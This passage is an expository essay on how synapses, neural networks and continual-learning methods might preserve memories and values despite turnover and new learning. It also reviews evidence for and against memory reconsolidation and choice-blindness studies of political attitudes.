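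His evidence that new connections are lost comes largely from the same motor-learning studies that others cite for the opposite view. Abraham and colleagues stress that mice retain a skill in proportion to the number of new spines they keep. If half or more of neocortical spines are permanent, as Attardo and colleagues estimate, many spines could still store memories despite turnover. The argument from turnover is strongest for the hippocampus, where few neuroscientists expect memories to be stored permanently.

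Other experiments are harder to explain on the synaptic view. In one, a drug that blocks protein synthesis made mice forget their fear of a place and removed the strengthening of the synapses that the researchers measured. When the researchers then used light to activate the neurons that had been active during the original training, the fear returned. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, a brief reminder restored a memory after the synaptic growth that accompanied it had disappeared. Researchers also injected RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks into untrained ones, which then withdrew more strongly from a touch. Glanzman, who took part in the RNA experiment, also co-wrote the 2019 review with Abraham and a third author.

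The review offers partial replies. In the mouse experiment, other synapses in the circuit may have kept the memory, and the drug may not have blocked all protein synthesis. In a dish, the average strengthening of synapses by the RNA was not statistically significant, and in the 1960s similar claims about transferring memories were discredited when others could not reproduce the results. A more general objection is that a neuron has thousands of synapses and learning may change only a few. Nobody has explained how a molecule in the cell's nucleus could record which ones changed.

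Two further experiments support the view that synapses store memories. In the first, researchers taught animals to fear stimulation of a nerve pathway into the amygdala, a region involved in fear. They then removed the fear by weakening the pathway's synapses and restored it by strengthening them again. In the second, two fear memories shared some neurons, and altering the synapses for one memory changed only that memory. This would be hard to explain if the whole memory were stored inside the shared neurons.

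Yet an animal that no longer shows a memory may still have it, like the mice that seemed to have forgotten their fear until light brought it back. Shrinking spines or weakening a pathway could likewise block access to a memory stored elsewhere. Abraham and colleagues still consider synapses central, and suggest that mechanisms within and between cells may both contribute, in proportions that depend on the kind of memory. They also suggest that many different patterns of connection may produce the same response to the same situation, so individual synapses could change as long as the overall pattern still worked. This would resolve Trettenbrein's puzzle while keeping memory in synapses.

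### From maze skills and fears to human values

In neuroscience, "value" usually means how good or bad an animal expects something to be, such as a sip of juice or an electric shock. Neurons that code value are closer to human priorities than neurons that track position in a maze. *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research* describes work by Grewe and colleagues, who followed more than a hundred neurons in the amygdala for six days while animals learned that a signal predicted something unpleasant, and then that it no longer did. After the animals learned the association, the neurons' response to the signal became more like their response to the unpleasant event.

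Other studies of the amygdala suggest some constancy. Mau and colleagues cite one in which neurons active while an animal learned a fear were active again when it recalled the fear several days later. But a few days is too short to compare with the parietal cortex, where neurons' roles were also fairly steady within a day and changed greatly only over weeks. A learned fear of one signal is also closer to an attitude than to a value in Schwartz's sense.

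Driscoll and colleagues recorded their mice for a month, which is about the same fraction of a two-year life as three years are of an eighty-year one. That matches the shorter human panels but not the twelve-year one, and there is no reason to think that the rate of synaptic change scales with lifespan. The measures also differ. Stable performance in the maze meant that mice kept making about as many correct turns, whereas stability in people meant keeping a ranking among conflicting priorities, such as achievement and benevolence, in situations nobody had trained them for.

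An experiment on something closer to human values would give animals repeated choices between things they want, such as food, company and safety, and record whether each animal's order of preference held for months without training. It would follow the same neurons throughout in the amygdala and in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes whose neurons respond to how much an animal wants what is on offer. If the preferences held while the neurons' roles changed, that would show that drift is compatible with stable preferences, which are much more like values than a learned left turn at a black wall is.

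## Models of how a changing network keeps old learning

The mice in the virtual maze kept turning the right way while most of the neurons involved changed their roles. To study how this could happen, theorists build simplified networks in which they can track every connection and repeat the same training with a different learning rule. Their models deal with memories and skills, not values. But if synapses store a person's values, those values, like anything else learned, can be lost when the synapses' material wears out or when new learning overwrites them.

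At least in theory, old learning is easier to protect from the loss of molecules than from new learning. Fusi, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, notes in *Memory capacity of neural network models* that the molecules known to take part in synaptic plasticity last only a few hours to a few months. In 1984, Francis Crick suggested how a synapse's strength could outlast its molecules. If a synapse is strong when most copies of some molecule in it are switched on, and the active copies switch on each new one, the synapse can replace every molecule and stay strong. Fusi (2021) describes later models of this kind for CaMKII, a protein important in the first stages of strengthening. The mechanism does not stop new learning from overwriting the old.

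### How fast simple synapses forget

In the early 1990s, a group led by Daniel Amit tried to build a memory network on an electronic chip, but new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store almost nothing. This was surprising because models from the 1980s had suggested that the number of memories a network could hold grows in proportion to its size. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, trace those models' error to the seemingly harmless assumption that synaptic strength has no limits.

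The simplest synapse with limits has two states, weak and strong. Each new memory pushes a random half of the synapses towards strong and the other half towards weak, and each synapse responds with probability q. A synapse that responds matches the new pattern for certain, while one that doesn't respond matches it half the time by chance. Added up over N synapses, the extra agreement gives a signal of qN. All the other memories contribute random matches and mismatches, which add up to noise of about √N. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore starts at q√N. Each later memory overwrites a share q of what is left, so after t later memories

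signal-to-noise ratio = q√N × e^(−qt)

Theorists usually count a memory as lost when the ratio falls to 1, which happens after ln(q√N) ÷ q later memories. Take 100 million synapses (N = 10⁸, so √N = 10,000). If q = 1, the ratio starts at 10,000 and the memory survives about 9 later ones. If q = 0.01, the ratio starts at 100 but the memory survives about 460 later ones, so a person who stored one memory a minute would lose each of them within eight hours. The formula assumes that the pushes reach each synapse at random moments, on average one per memory. If every memory reached every synapse exactly once, synapses with q = 1 would lose the old memory as soon as the next one was stored.

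With fast synapses (q = 1), a network with a hundred times as many synapses would keep a memory through only two or three additional memories. Slower synapses keep memories longer but store them more weakly, a trade-off known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. The longest lifetime comes at q of about 0.00027, where a memory survives some 3,700 later ones. But its signal-to-noise ratio then starts at only 2.7, so the network would barely have learned it.

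### Synapses with several time scales

One way a network can keep old learning while it changes is for each synapse to have parts that change at different speeds. In the cascade model, which Fusi, Drew and Abbott published in 2005, a synapse is either weak or strong, but each state has several levels with different probabilities of switching. Suppose the probability halves from one level to the next. A strong synapse at the first level becomes weak at the next signal to weaken, while one at the eighth level has a 1 in 128 chance of doing so. A signal that matches the synapse's current state moves it to a deeper level without changing its strength, which is a form of metaplasticity. At any time, some synapses switch easily enough to record new events while others retain old ones.

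In such models the signal fades roughly as 1/t, much more slowly than an exponential. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation* describes a later model by Benna and Fusi that slows the fading further, to 1/√t. They began by asking how slowly a memory can fade without making the synapse unworkable. A synapse's strength is the sum of all its past changes, each shrunk according to its age. If old changes never shrank, the sum would drift ever further from its starting point. If they shrink as 1/√t, the spread after 100 million memories is only about 4.4 times that of a single change, compared with about 140 times if they shrink as 1/t^(1/4). Since real synapses have a limited range, 1/√t is about the slowest fading that keeps their strength within it.

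Benna and Fusi use a row of beakers joined by tubes to explain how a synapse could keep old memories while storing new ones. The liquid in the first beaker stands for the synapse's strength. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to that beaker and weakening it removes some, and the levels then slowly even out along the row. With 31 identical beakers, memories fade at the right rate, but keeping a memory through 100 million later ones would take about 10,000 beakers. Benna and Fusi merged the beakers into larger and larger ones, turning 31 into five, and made each tube half as wide as the one before. The level in each beaker then changes about four times more slowly than in the one before it, so 13 beakers are enough to keep a memory that long. In a real synapse, the beakers would be biochemical processes.

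| Synapse | Starting signal-to-noise ratio | Fading | Later memories survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, q = 1 | 10,000 | e^(−t) | 9 |
| Two states, q = 0.01 | 100 | e^(−0.01t) | 460 |
| Two states, q = 0.00027 | 2.7 | e^(−0.00027t) | 3,700 |
| Cascade | Order of 10,000 | About 1/t | Order of 10,000 |
| Beakers | Order of 10,000 | About 1/√t | Up to the order of 100 million |

The table is for 100 million synapses, and its last two rows ignore constant factors. According to Benna and Fusi, memory lifetime grows with the square root of the number of synapses in the cascade model, and almost in proportion to that number in their own model. Their model also reproduces some findings about real memory, including that spaced practice has longer-lasting effects.

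Liquid flows both ways, so the deeper beakers can refill the first after a disturbance. A synapse strengthened by years of experience would weaken during a week of contrary experience, then recover most of its strength. People's attitudes behaved somewhat like this in the three-interview panels, where most changed answers looked like fluctuation around a settled position. The resemblance is suggestive at best, since careless answers to a questionnaire would produce the same pattern.

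### Why values may be easier to keep than single memories

These lifetimes come from a demanding test in which each memory is random, unrelated to any other and stored once. An ideal observer, who knows the state of every synapse, then tries to detect the memory. Benna and Fusi argue that results from this test often carry over to more general cases, and that a brain may remove whatever new events share with old ones before storing them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) uses their synapse model to counter forgetting in software agents that learn from rewards. The test's assumptions probably fail there, because successive changes to a connection are unlikely to be independent.

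Nobody learns to care about honesty from a single event, though. Suppose the crude two-state synapses with q = 0.01 store the same lesson once in every 50 memories. Each repetition adds to what remains of the earlier ones, and the ratio settles into a cycle, rising to about 250 after each lesson and falling to about 150 before the next. If the lessons stopped, the ratio would fall to 1 within about 550 memories, and the trace would be lost. Repetition can therefore largely make up for the lack of complicated synapses, as long as the person's surroundings keep supplying the lesson, which niche picking would help ensure. Synapses with slow components matter most when the surroundings change, as they did for the Polish migrants, whose rank order held up over 18 months.

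### Memories held by groups of synapses

The beaker model assumes that synapses survive, but in the brain, spines come and go. Fauth, Wörgötter and Tetzlaff (2015), in *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage*, start from the fact that two neurons often share several synapses. In real tissue, many pairs of neurons share none and a smaller group share several, but few pairs fall in between. In their model, new synapses form at a constant rate, and the rate at which existing ones disappear depends on how many the pair shares. At a medium level of activity, the connection is therefore stable with either no synapses or about five.

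Several synapses can keep two neurons connected even as each synapse is replaced. In a hypothetical case, each synapse has a 5 per cent chance of vanishing each day, so it lasts 20 days on average. If five synapses vanish independently at that rate and the neurons replace any losses overnight, the chance of losing all five on the same day is about one in three million. Every synapse could be new within a few months while the connection remained.

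In the simulations of 500 connections, information about the exact number of synapses in each connection was lost about as fast as single synapses turned over. Information about whether a connection was strong or absent lasted roughly a hundred times longer. Learning was still fast, because strong stimulation makes the empty state unstable, so the connection fills with synapses. When Fauth and colleagues fitted the model to data on mouse spines, memories lasted 100 days or more. That is far shorter than the decades over which people keep their values, so the model needs either a much sharper separation between the strong and empty states or some form of upkeep.

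*Homeostatic control of synaptic rewiring in recurrent networks* (Gallinaro, Gašparović and Rotter, 2022) shows that densely connected groups of neurons can form without the usual rule that neurons active together strengthen their connections. In the simulation, each neuron loses synapses when it fires above a set rate and grows them when it fires below. Stimulating a group makes its members shed connections. When the stimulation ends, they all fire too little at once, so they grow new connections largely with one another. Each ends up with about as many synapses as before, but more of them are within the group. The network's ordinary activity then looks almost unchanged, and the memory appears only when a cue arrives. The network stores memories quickly and forgets them slowly. If some human dispositions are stored like this, recordings of a resting brain could miss them.

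### Repair during rest

In *Self-organized reactivation maintains and reinforces memories despite synaptic turnover* (2019), Fauth and van Rossum trained a simulated network to hold several patterns, each stored in a group of strongly connected neurons. The network then alternated between sensory periods with random input and rest periods without input. During rest, a group could become active by itself because its members excited one another. Inhibition kept the other groups quiet until the active group's synapses tired and its activity died down.

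Each of these episodes strengthened the synapses within the group, and strong synapses were less likely to disappear. New synapses kept forming at random, and those that linked two members of a group survived. The network replaced about 10 per cent of the groups' synapses a day, yet the connections within groups grew denser and recall improved. Shortly after learning, the network began to make mistakes when more than 15 per cent of a cue was wrong. After repeated rests, it could handle cues with many more errors.

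The upkeep depended on regular rest. Without rest, the connections decayed within days, and when sensory periods lasted more than about 20 hours, the groups lost synapses. Blocking the creation and removal of synapses after learning did not protect the memories. They held for several days, until a longer stretch without rest weakened the synapses so much that the groups could no longer reactivate, and all the memories were lost. In this model, turnover helps preserve a memory by adding synapses that make it more robust.

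A group also has to be strong enough to reactivate. Groups below a threshold fade away, while those above it move towards a fixed number of synapses, however many they started with. This would make a person's established dispositions more uniform in strength over time, while faint ones disappeared. But the model contains only a handful of patterns in a small network, where each group has a chance to reactivate, so it does not show that thousands of memories could all reactivate often enough.

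### A fast hippocampus and a slow cortex

In complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland and others proposed in 1995, the hippocampus learns quickly and keeps events apart by storing them in largely separate groups of neurons. The cortex learns slowly, in connections that many memories share, and so picks up what those memories have in common. Because the connections are shared, learning a new fact quickly and in isolation would overwrite old knowledge, as happened in McCloskey and Cohen's network when it went from the ones to the twos. In the theory, the hippocampus stores the new event at once and replays it to the cortex many times, mixed with older experience, so that the cortex changes a little at each replay.

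Suppose a woman has found strangers trustworthy in 95 encounters out of 100, and her cortex holds a trust score of 0.95. Then a stranger robs her. Her hippocampus records the robbery after one event. Her cortex moves the score only 1 per cent of the way towards each experience, so the robbery itself lowers it to 0.94. If the hippocampus then replayed only the robbery a hundred times, the score would fall to about 0.35. If the replays drew evenly on all 101 encounters, the score would stay close to 95 ÷ 101, or 0.94.

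Slow learning therefore protects a settled priority only if replay mixes old and new in the right proportions. Experiments that interrupted bursts of activity in rats' hippocampi show that the bursts help new learning, but not that the brain gets those proportions right. Fauth and van Rossum add that the hippocampus cannot be essential for keeping old memories in the cortex, citing the patient H.M., who had lost most of his hippocampus. In their model, the cortex reactivates its memories without help. Both could be true if the hippocampus is needed to settle a memory and the cortex can then maintain it.

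### Penalties on important weights

Engineers face the same problem in artificial networks. An article by IBM sorts their solutions into three groups: replaying earlier data, limiting how far important weights can move, and adding new capacity for new skills. The best-known method in the second group is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017.

Its penalty comes from a rule of probability. After the old task, some values of a weight θ (theta) explain the old data better than others. For data that are independent given the weights,

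log probability of θ given old and new data = log probability of the new data given θ + log probability of θ given the old data + constant

Near the best old value θ*, the probability of θ given the old data looks roughly like a bell curve, whose logarithm is −½F(θ − θ*)² plus a constant. F, the Fisher information, measures how sharp the curve is. If F is large, even a small move would spoil performance on the old task. If it is small, the weight hardly matters. Turning the sign round to get a loss, which training makes as small as possible, gives

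total loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) × F × (θ − θ*)²

The setting λ (lambda) controls how much the old task counts relative to the new one. For a weight whose best value for the old task is 0, with a new-task loss of ½(θ − 1)² and λ = 1, the total loss is smallest where (θ − 1) + Fθ = 0, so θ = 1 ÷ (1 + F). An important weight with F = 100 moves about 1 per cent of the way to its new optimum, and an unimportant one with F = 0.01 moves about 99 per cent.

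The method can add another penalty for each task learned. If twenty earlier tasks each gave a weight F = 1 and agreed on its best value, the next task would move the weight only 1/21 of the way, or about 5 per cent, towards that task's best value. The weight's resistance to change grows with experience and has no turning point, much like that of adults in the increasing-persistence account.

The usual form of the method treats each weight separately, which causes trouble when a disposition depends on a relation between weights. The shop program was candid because its weights of 0.5 for any purchase and −0.5 for a known fault cancelled out for faulty goods. Suppose the developer measures F on faulty goods alone, so that F = 1 for both weights, and then trains the program to give sound goods a score of 1. With λ = 1, the purchase weight rises to 0.75 and the fault weight does not change, so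 faulty goods score 0.25. With λ = 100, faulty goods score almost 0, but sound goods score only 0.505, so the program has hardly learned to sell. Training with this penalty cannot reach the weights of 1 and −1 that alternating sound and faulty goods produced, because it penalizes a change in either weight even when the two changes would cancel out.

### Loss of plasticity and the cost of remembering

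A network can also fail in the opposite way and stop learning, a problem called loss of plasticity. One cause involves a common type of artificial unit that outputs the sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes the sum below zero for every example, the unit receives no further corrections and keeps outputting zero. A network trained on one task after another can accumulate such units. Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to loss of plasticity in 2024, and engineers have since looked for ways to keep networks trainable.

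Resetting a network's weights at the start of each task restores its ability to learn but erases what it knew. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, ask when resetting is worth that loss. They compare a learner that resets and trains only on the current task with one that trains on all tasks so far, measuring each learner's average error over its lifetime. The learner that trains on all tasks starts each new one with an advantage, but it also has a permanent bias if earlier tasks conflict with the current one.

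Lanzillotta and colleagues show that keeping past learning is better than starting afresh only for tasks shorter than a threshold length. For example, if starting afresh causes 50 extra mistakes in total and keeping the past causes one extra mistake in every ten decisions, the threshold is 500 decisions. They found the same pattern in experiments on image classification and on learning from rewards. When the environment drifted in a controlled way, training on a limited window of recent tasks worked better than either starting afresh or keeping everything.

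They argue that most methods against forgetting implicitly assume that future tasks will resemble past ones. By their measure, an adult who keeps the priorities of her youth after her country has changed may be learning badly. But they limit the claim to learners judged purely by current performance, and accept that remembering everything is still the right standard when memory matters for other reasons. Values are probably such a case, since a person who gave up honesty because her new workplace rewarded lying would have adapted well by this measure.

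### How each method shapes drift

Both kinds of failure show up in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026). Si and Qin trained an image-recognition network on 20 tasks in a row, each with five new categories of picture. After every task they showed it the same test pictures from the first task and compared its internal responses with earlier ones. They tested training without protection, elastic weight consolidation, replay with 300 stored pictures per category, and "learning without forgetting", in which the network has to keep giving roughly the answers it gave earlier. For each condition, they trained ten networks from different starting points.

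| Method | Old tasks | New tasks | Internal responses to old pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Quickly lost | Learned well | Old solution overwritten |
| Replay | Best retained overall | Learned well | Drifted steadily |
| Learning without forgetting | Better retained than with no protection | Learned | Drifted at an intermediate rate |
| Strong elastic weight consolidation | Little changed | Learned poorly | Almost frozen |

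With replay, the network's performance stayed steady while its activity changed, as Driscoll and colleagues had seen in mice. Pictures of the same category still produced responses similar to one another, although the responses themselves had changed. Layers close to the output drifted faster than early ones. Si and Qin found much the same in a different type of network that learned 18 simple cognitive tasks in sequence. With replay, its accuracy on nearly every earlier task stayed at 95 per cent or higher, but the correlation between its activity patterns at the start and end of the sequence fell to 0.59.

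The researchers tested whether drift and learning go together by adding a penalty to the replay method for any change in the responses to old pictures. The stronger the penalty, the less the network drifted. Its accuracy on the first task held steady, but it learned new tasks less well. Protecting the old responses was therefore unnecessary for keeping the skill.

The penalty may have hindered learning for reasons unrelated to drift itself. Si and Qin accept that drift might help learning or might only accompany the weight changes that learning requires. They did not match the methods on how much each retained or learned, and they tested elastic weight consolidation at only one, very strong setting, so a milder one might have done better. At test time, every network was given the task each picture came from, which makes forgetting less likely. Si and Qin add that artificial replay is not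 a model of the cells involved in hippocampal replay. Their results show that one learning rule can produce both stable skills and drifting activity, but not that the brain uses that rule.

### Several update speeds in one language model

Most language models already work at two speeds. Their attention layers, which combine information across the text, adapt to every new word. Their feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training, do not change once training ends. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, November 2025) presented a Google design that adds speeds in between.

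The full paper, by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025), replaces the single feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks, each of which updates after a set number of steps. If three blocks update every 1, 16 and 256 steps, then after 256 steps the fast block has changed 256 times, the middle one 16 times and the slow one once. Each update adds up the corrections since the block's last update, so opposing corrections from different stretches of text can cancel out before they reach the slow block. When a faster block loses something, a slower one may still hold it, and training can restore it to the faster block. This resembles Benna and Fusi's beakers, except that different parts of the network have different speeds, instead of every synapse having all of them.

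The researchers tested the idea by converting small, publicly available Llama models and training them further on 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In three tests where the models had to learn new categories of text in stages, the converted models were more accurate than elastic weight consolidation and two other methods. In another test, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their input and then translated both into English. An ordinary model translated much worse when it learned the languages one after the other than when it learned each separately. A version with three added levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary model had when it learned each language separately.

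These results are the developers' own, from small models, and concern knowledge and skill, not character. The design imitates only the fast stage of consolidation and leaves out replay during sleep, which Behrouz and colleagues call equally or even more important. In the IBM article, the company's Gabe Goodhart said the results do not solve forgetting, though spreading updates over several time scales may reduce it.

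### What the models protect

None of these mechanisms distinguishes a value from any other learning, so they would preserve a prejudice as well as a principle. The beaker model retains any change that is pushed onto a synapse, and reactivation retains any pattern strong enough to restart itself. Engineers' methods usually estimate what is important from the old training data, but the most important dispositions may be among the least used.

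In the shop program, a weight's F is the average squared input on its connection. If one old customer in a hundred asked about a faulty product, F would be 0.01 for the fault weight and 1 for the weight that applies to every purchase. Elastic weight consolidation would then let the fault weight move 99 per cent of the way towards whatever value a new task required. Replay with a random sample would do little better, because 300 stored sales would include only about three faulty products. A developer can store more of these sales or count each one more heavily, but only after deciding that candour matters and finding examples that show it.

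People seem to keep some values that they seldom act on. An official may go twenty years without being offered a bribe and still refuse the first one. She may still have used the value often in that time, when judging colleagues, reading about scandals or imagining what she would do. Feelings may also help some memories last, much as strong stimulation at one sea-slug synapse made a weak change at another last. No model described here includes either process, so none explains why the official's honesty should outlast her memory of a telephone number she dialled every day.

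## Laboratory experiments on reactivated memories and beliefs

Each time the official who refuses bribes thinks about honesty, recalling that value may help to keep it in place, as replay would. But if the theory of reconsolidation is right, recall also makes a memory changeable until the brain stabilises it again, so an adult's values might be easiest to change while she is using them.

### A recalled fear in rats

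*Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* traces the idea to a 1968 experiment in which animals learned that a burst of noise came with a foot shock. An electroconvulsive shock immediately after this training impaired the memory. The same treatment a day later did not, unless the animals had just heard the noise again.

Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, applied the same logic using a drug with a known effect, delivered to a specific part of the brain. They taught rats to fear a sound by pairing it with a shock. A day later they played the sound again so that the rats recalled the fear, then infused anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, into the part of the amygdala that probably stores such fears. On later tests the rats behaved as if they had forgotten what the sound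 meant.

Rats that received the drug without hearing the sound kept their fear, so the drug alone did not damage the memory. Rats that received it six hours after the reminder also kept their fear, which suggests that the memory was vulnerable for only a few hours. When the researchers waited 14 days instead of one before the reminder, the drug still caused forgetting.

That last result was hard to reconcile with the usual theory that a memory goes from fragile to stable only once. A two-week-old memory should already have been stable, so the drug should not have affected it. The experiment implied that the brain must rebuild a settled memory after using it and could rebuild it differently, much as an AI agent with external memory can reread a note and save a changed version.

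Other laboratories found that rodents similarly forgot fears of places, aversions to tastes that had made them ill, and routes through a water maze. *Protein degradation and protein synthesis in long-term memory formation* also lists exceptions. For example, blocking protein synthesis in the hippocampus after recall did not affect a learned avoidance, although blocking it in the amygdala did.

### Propranolol and retraining in people

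Researchers cannot give people anisomycin, because a dose large enough to cause forgetting would be severely toxic. They used propranolol instead, which blocks receptors for adrenaline and related messengers. Signals through these receptors contribute to protein synthesis, and propranolol after recall had caused forgetting in rats. In 2009 Kindt and colleagues reported that combining the drug with recall weakened a learned fear in people too. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* describes a later experiment in which the drug's effect on fear did not last.

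Another method uses new learning instead of a drug. If an animal hears a feared sound many times without a shock, its fear declines, a change psychologists call extinction. The fear often comes back after a delay, in a different place or after an unexpected shock. Many researchers therefore think extinction adds a second memory ("this sound is safe") that competes with the first, although *Memory engram stability and flexibility* notes that others have found signs of real unlearning. In 2009 Monfils and colleagues reported that rats' fear did not return if extinction began within six hours of a single reminder. They argued that the safe experience had become part of the original memory while that memory was open to change.

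Schiller and colleagues tested this on people in 2010. Participants saw a blue and a yellow square, one of which came with a mild shock to the wrist on 37.5 per cent of its appearances. The researchers measured fear by how much more participants' skin conductance, which rises with sweating, responded to that square than to the other. The next day everyone saw both squares repeatedly without shocks. One group had seen a single reminder of the feared square ten minutes before, another six hours before, and a third had seen no reminder. A day later the fear had returned in every group except the ten-minute group. A year later, unexpected shocks revived the fear in some participants from the other two groups, but not in the ten-minute group.

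Psychiatrists hoped to treat post-traumatic stress with such a procedure, and it seemed to work on desires as well as fears. *Modulation of memory reconsolidation by adjacent novel tasks* describes a study of heroin users in which a 45-minute extinction session after a drug-related reminder reduced craving for at least six months. A craving guides choices over months, so it is closer to a value than fear of a coloured square is.

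### Failed replications

Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, repeated the main part of Schiller's experiment with 62 people in each of two groups. The design had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a benefit from the reminder as large as the average reported in earlier human studies. By the end of extinction, the difference in skin response between the squares had fallen to 0.01 in both groups. The next day it was 0.22 with the reminder and 0.17 without it. Fear came back in both groups, if anything slightly more strongly in the reminder group, whose memory was supposed to have been open to change.

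Repeating the experiment also exposed a problem with how the original excluded participants. Schiller and colleagues had left out people who did not learn or unlearn the fear, but when Chalkia and colleagues applied the published rule, they had to exclude far more people than the 2010 paper had. Schiller's team then supplied corrected criteria, and in 2018 they published an addendum explaining that they had judged the recordings by eye during data collection and analysis. By the addendum's criteria, they had wrongly excluded nine people and wrongly kept three. Deciding whom to exclude while the results are visible can unintentionally bias an experiment.

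Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, tested a different kind of memory. In a well-known study from 2003, people learned to tap a sequence of keys such as 4-1-3-4-2. A day later they practised it briefly and then learned a new sequence. On the third day their accuracy on the old sequence had dropped by about 57 per cent, while people who had learned the new sequence without first practising the old one had improved. Hardwicke and colleagues repeated the experiment four times, with 64 people in all, and found an average drop of less than 1 per cent. In three more experiments, 48 people memorised strings like telephone numbers or passwords. Those who recalled the old string before learning a new one later scored 0.64, where 1 is perfect recall, and those who did not scored 0.49. The difference was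 not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts.

Studies of memory for lists have had similar trouble. *Controlling unwanted memories* describes an experiment in which people learned a set of 20 objects and, two days later, a second set. Those reminded of the first set before learning the second later mixed objects from the second into their recall of the first. Wichert and colleagues found that new pictures disturbed memory for old ones if people studied the new pictures several times just after a reminder. According to FORRT's *Updating of episodic memories depends on the strength of new learning*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, a 2017 replication attempt found little support for the key difference between learning after a reminder and learning without one.

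A 2016 meta-analysis found that recalling a fear before extinction had a small to moderate benefit in humans but no significant benefit in animals. Larger effects tended to come from smaller samples, which can happen when small studies with null results go unpublished. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of such publication bias in studies of rodents' fear of places. More recently, *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* reported that people lost a fear after a reminder and extinction, but that recall's own contribution "remains unclear".

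### Surprise, age and strength as limits

Defenders of reconsolidation reply that recall opens a memory only under certain conditions. The most prominent is surprise, a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. According to *An integrative model of perseverative thinking*, recall alone is not enough, and such a mismatch is one thing that can open a memory. Researchers have also proposed that old memories and strongly trained ones resist reopening. If these conditions matter, a failed replication may only have used the wrong kind of reminder.

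Almost any failure could be excused in this way, because no two experiments are identical and a defender can always call some difference a limit. The 2016 meta-analysis did find that the benefit varied with the number of learning trials, the length of the shock and whether researchers asked participants what they expected, but those comparisons rested on a few small studies. Chalkia and colleagues argue that looking for limits makes sense only after a close, large replication has shown that the effect exists, and their own replication found no effect.

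*Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* reports a fair test of a limit on reconsolidation, because the researchers specified the limit beforehand. Their laboratory had earlier found that reconsolidation requires surprise. Participants took propranolol after a reminder that contained one surprise, several or none. The drug should have weakened their fear only after a single surprise, but the researchers found no sign of that. This is not clear evidence against the theory, though, because the comparison groups, whose fear should have lasted, did not clearly retain it.

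The argument about limits matters less for values, though. An adult's concern for honesty is decades old and well practised, and the situations that call for it rarely surprise her. If the proposed limits are real, her values are among the memories that recall is least likely to reopen. If the limits are only excuses, the human evidence that recall reopens memories is weak anyway.

### Erased or out of reach

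Even the rats' forgetting may have another explanation, which is that the memory survives but the animal cannot retrieve it. A person who cannot think of a colleague's name at a party may recall it at once in the office, where the surroundings supply cues. Anisomycin could similarly make a memory hard to retrieve, for instance by putting the brain in an unusual state during recall that is absent at the later test. Hardwicke and colleagues point out that experimentally induced forgetting is often temporary, and that researchers studying reconsolidation often overlook retrieval failure as an explanation.

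In later experiments, researchers tried to bring back fears that the drug had removed in rats after recall. Fear usually returns after ordinary extinction, either with time or after a reminder shock, but these fears did not. This favours erasure but cannot prove it, because some untried cue might still bring the fear back, as light did in the mice whose fear had seemed lost after a similar drug.

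Whether a value has been overwritten or has only become inaccessible would matter a great deal. If a young man's piety became inaccessible during a year abroad, hearing familiar hymns at home could bring it back. If recalling it among sceptics had overwritten it, he could regain it only by learning it again.

### Altered answers on political surveys

These experiments concern fears, cravings, finger movements and lists. The closest experiments on beliefs also ask people to revisit a view they already hold, but they change what people think their position was. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues developed the method, called choice blindness. In the original version, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes handed them the other face as if they had chosen it. Many did not notice and explained why they preferred it.

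In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) applied the trick to a paper survey of moral principles and current moral controversies. They reversed two of each person's answers, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. Many then argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just written. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) ran a similar test during a Swedish election campaign. They altered answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions, and participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes.

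People can miss a reversal of their answers without changing their minds, and the researchers in these studies revealed the trick too soon to tell whether any new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, postponed the reveal for a week. They asked 140 people at Lund University, and later 232 more, to mark their agreement with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. One statement proposed returning control of Swedish elementary schools from local councils to the state. A program secretly moved two of each participant's answers to the other side of the midpoint, and the experimenter then went over those two and two unchanged answers with the participant. Half of the participants only confirmed each answer, while the others also explained it. Everyone rated the same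 statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they accepted one, their later ratings moved towards it. Adding up the estimates that Strandberg and colleagues give for the two experiments together produces these average shifts:

| Accepted altered answers | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Participant only confirmed the answer | About 20 points | About 10 points |
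| Participant also explained it | About 30 points | About 20 points |

A week later, 41 per cent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original. For answers the program had not changed, the figures were 12 and 17 per cent.

The table exaggerates how easily opinions change, because people with weak or uncertain opinions were more likely to accept an altered answer. The program chose at random which answers to alter, so a fairer test compares all the altered answers, noticed or not, with the unaltered ones. On that comparison, altering an answer shifted opinions by 12 or 13 points within minutes, and by about 5 points a week later in the first experiment and 7 in the second. Having to explain an answer made a statistically significant difference only among accepted answers, not across all the altered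 ones. People who had to explain corrected the alterations somewhat more often, so those who still accepted them may have cared less to begin with.

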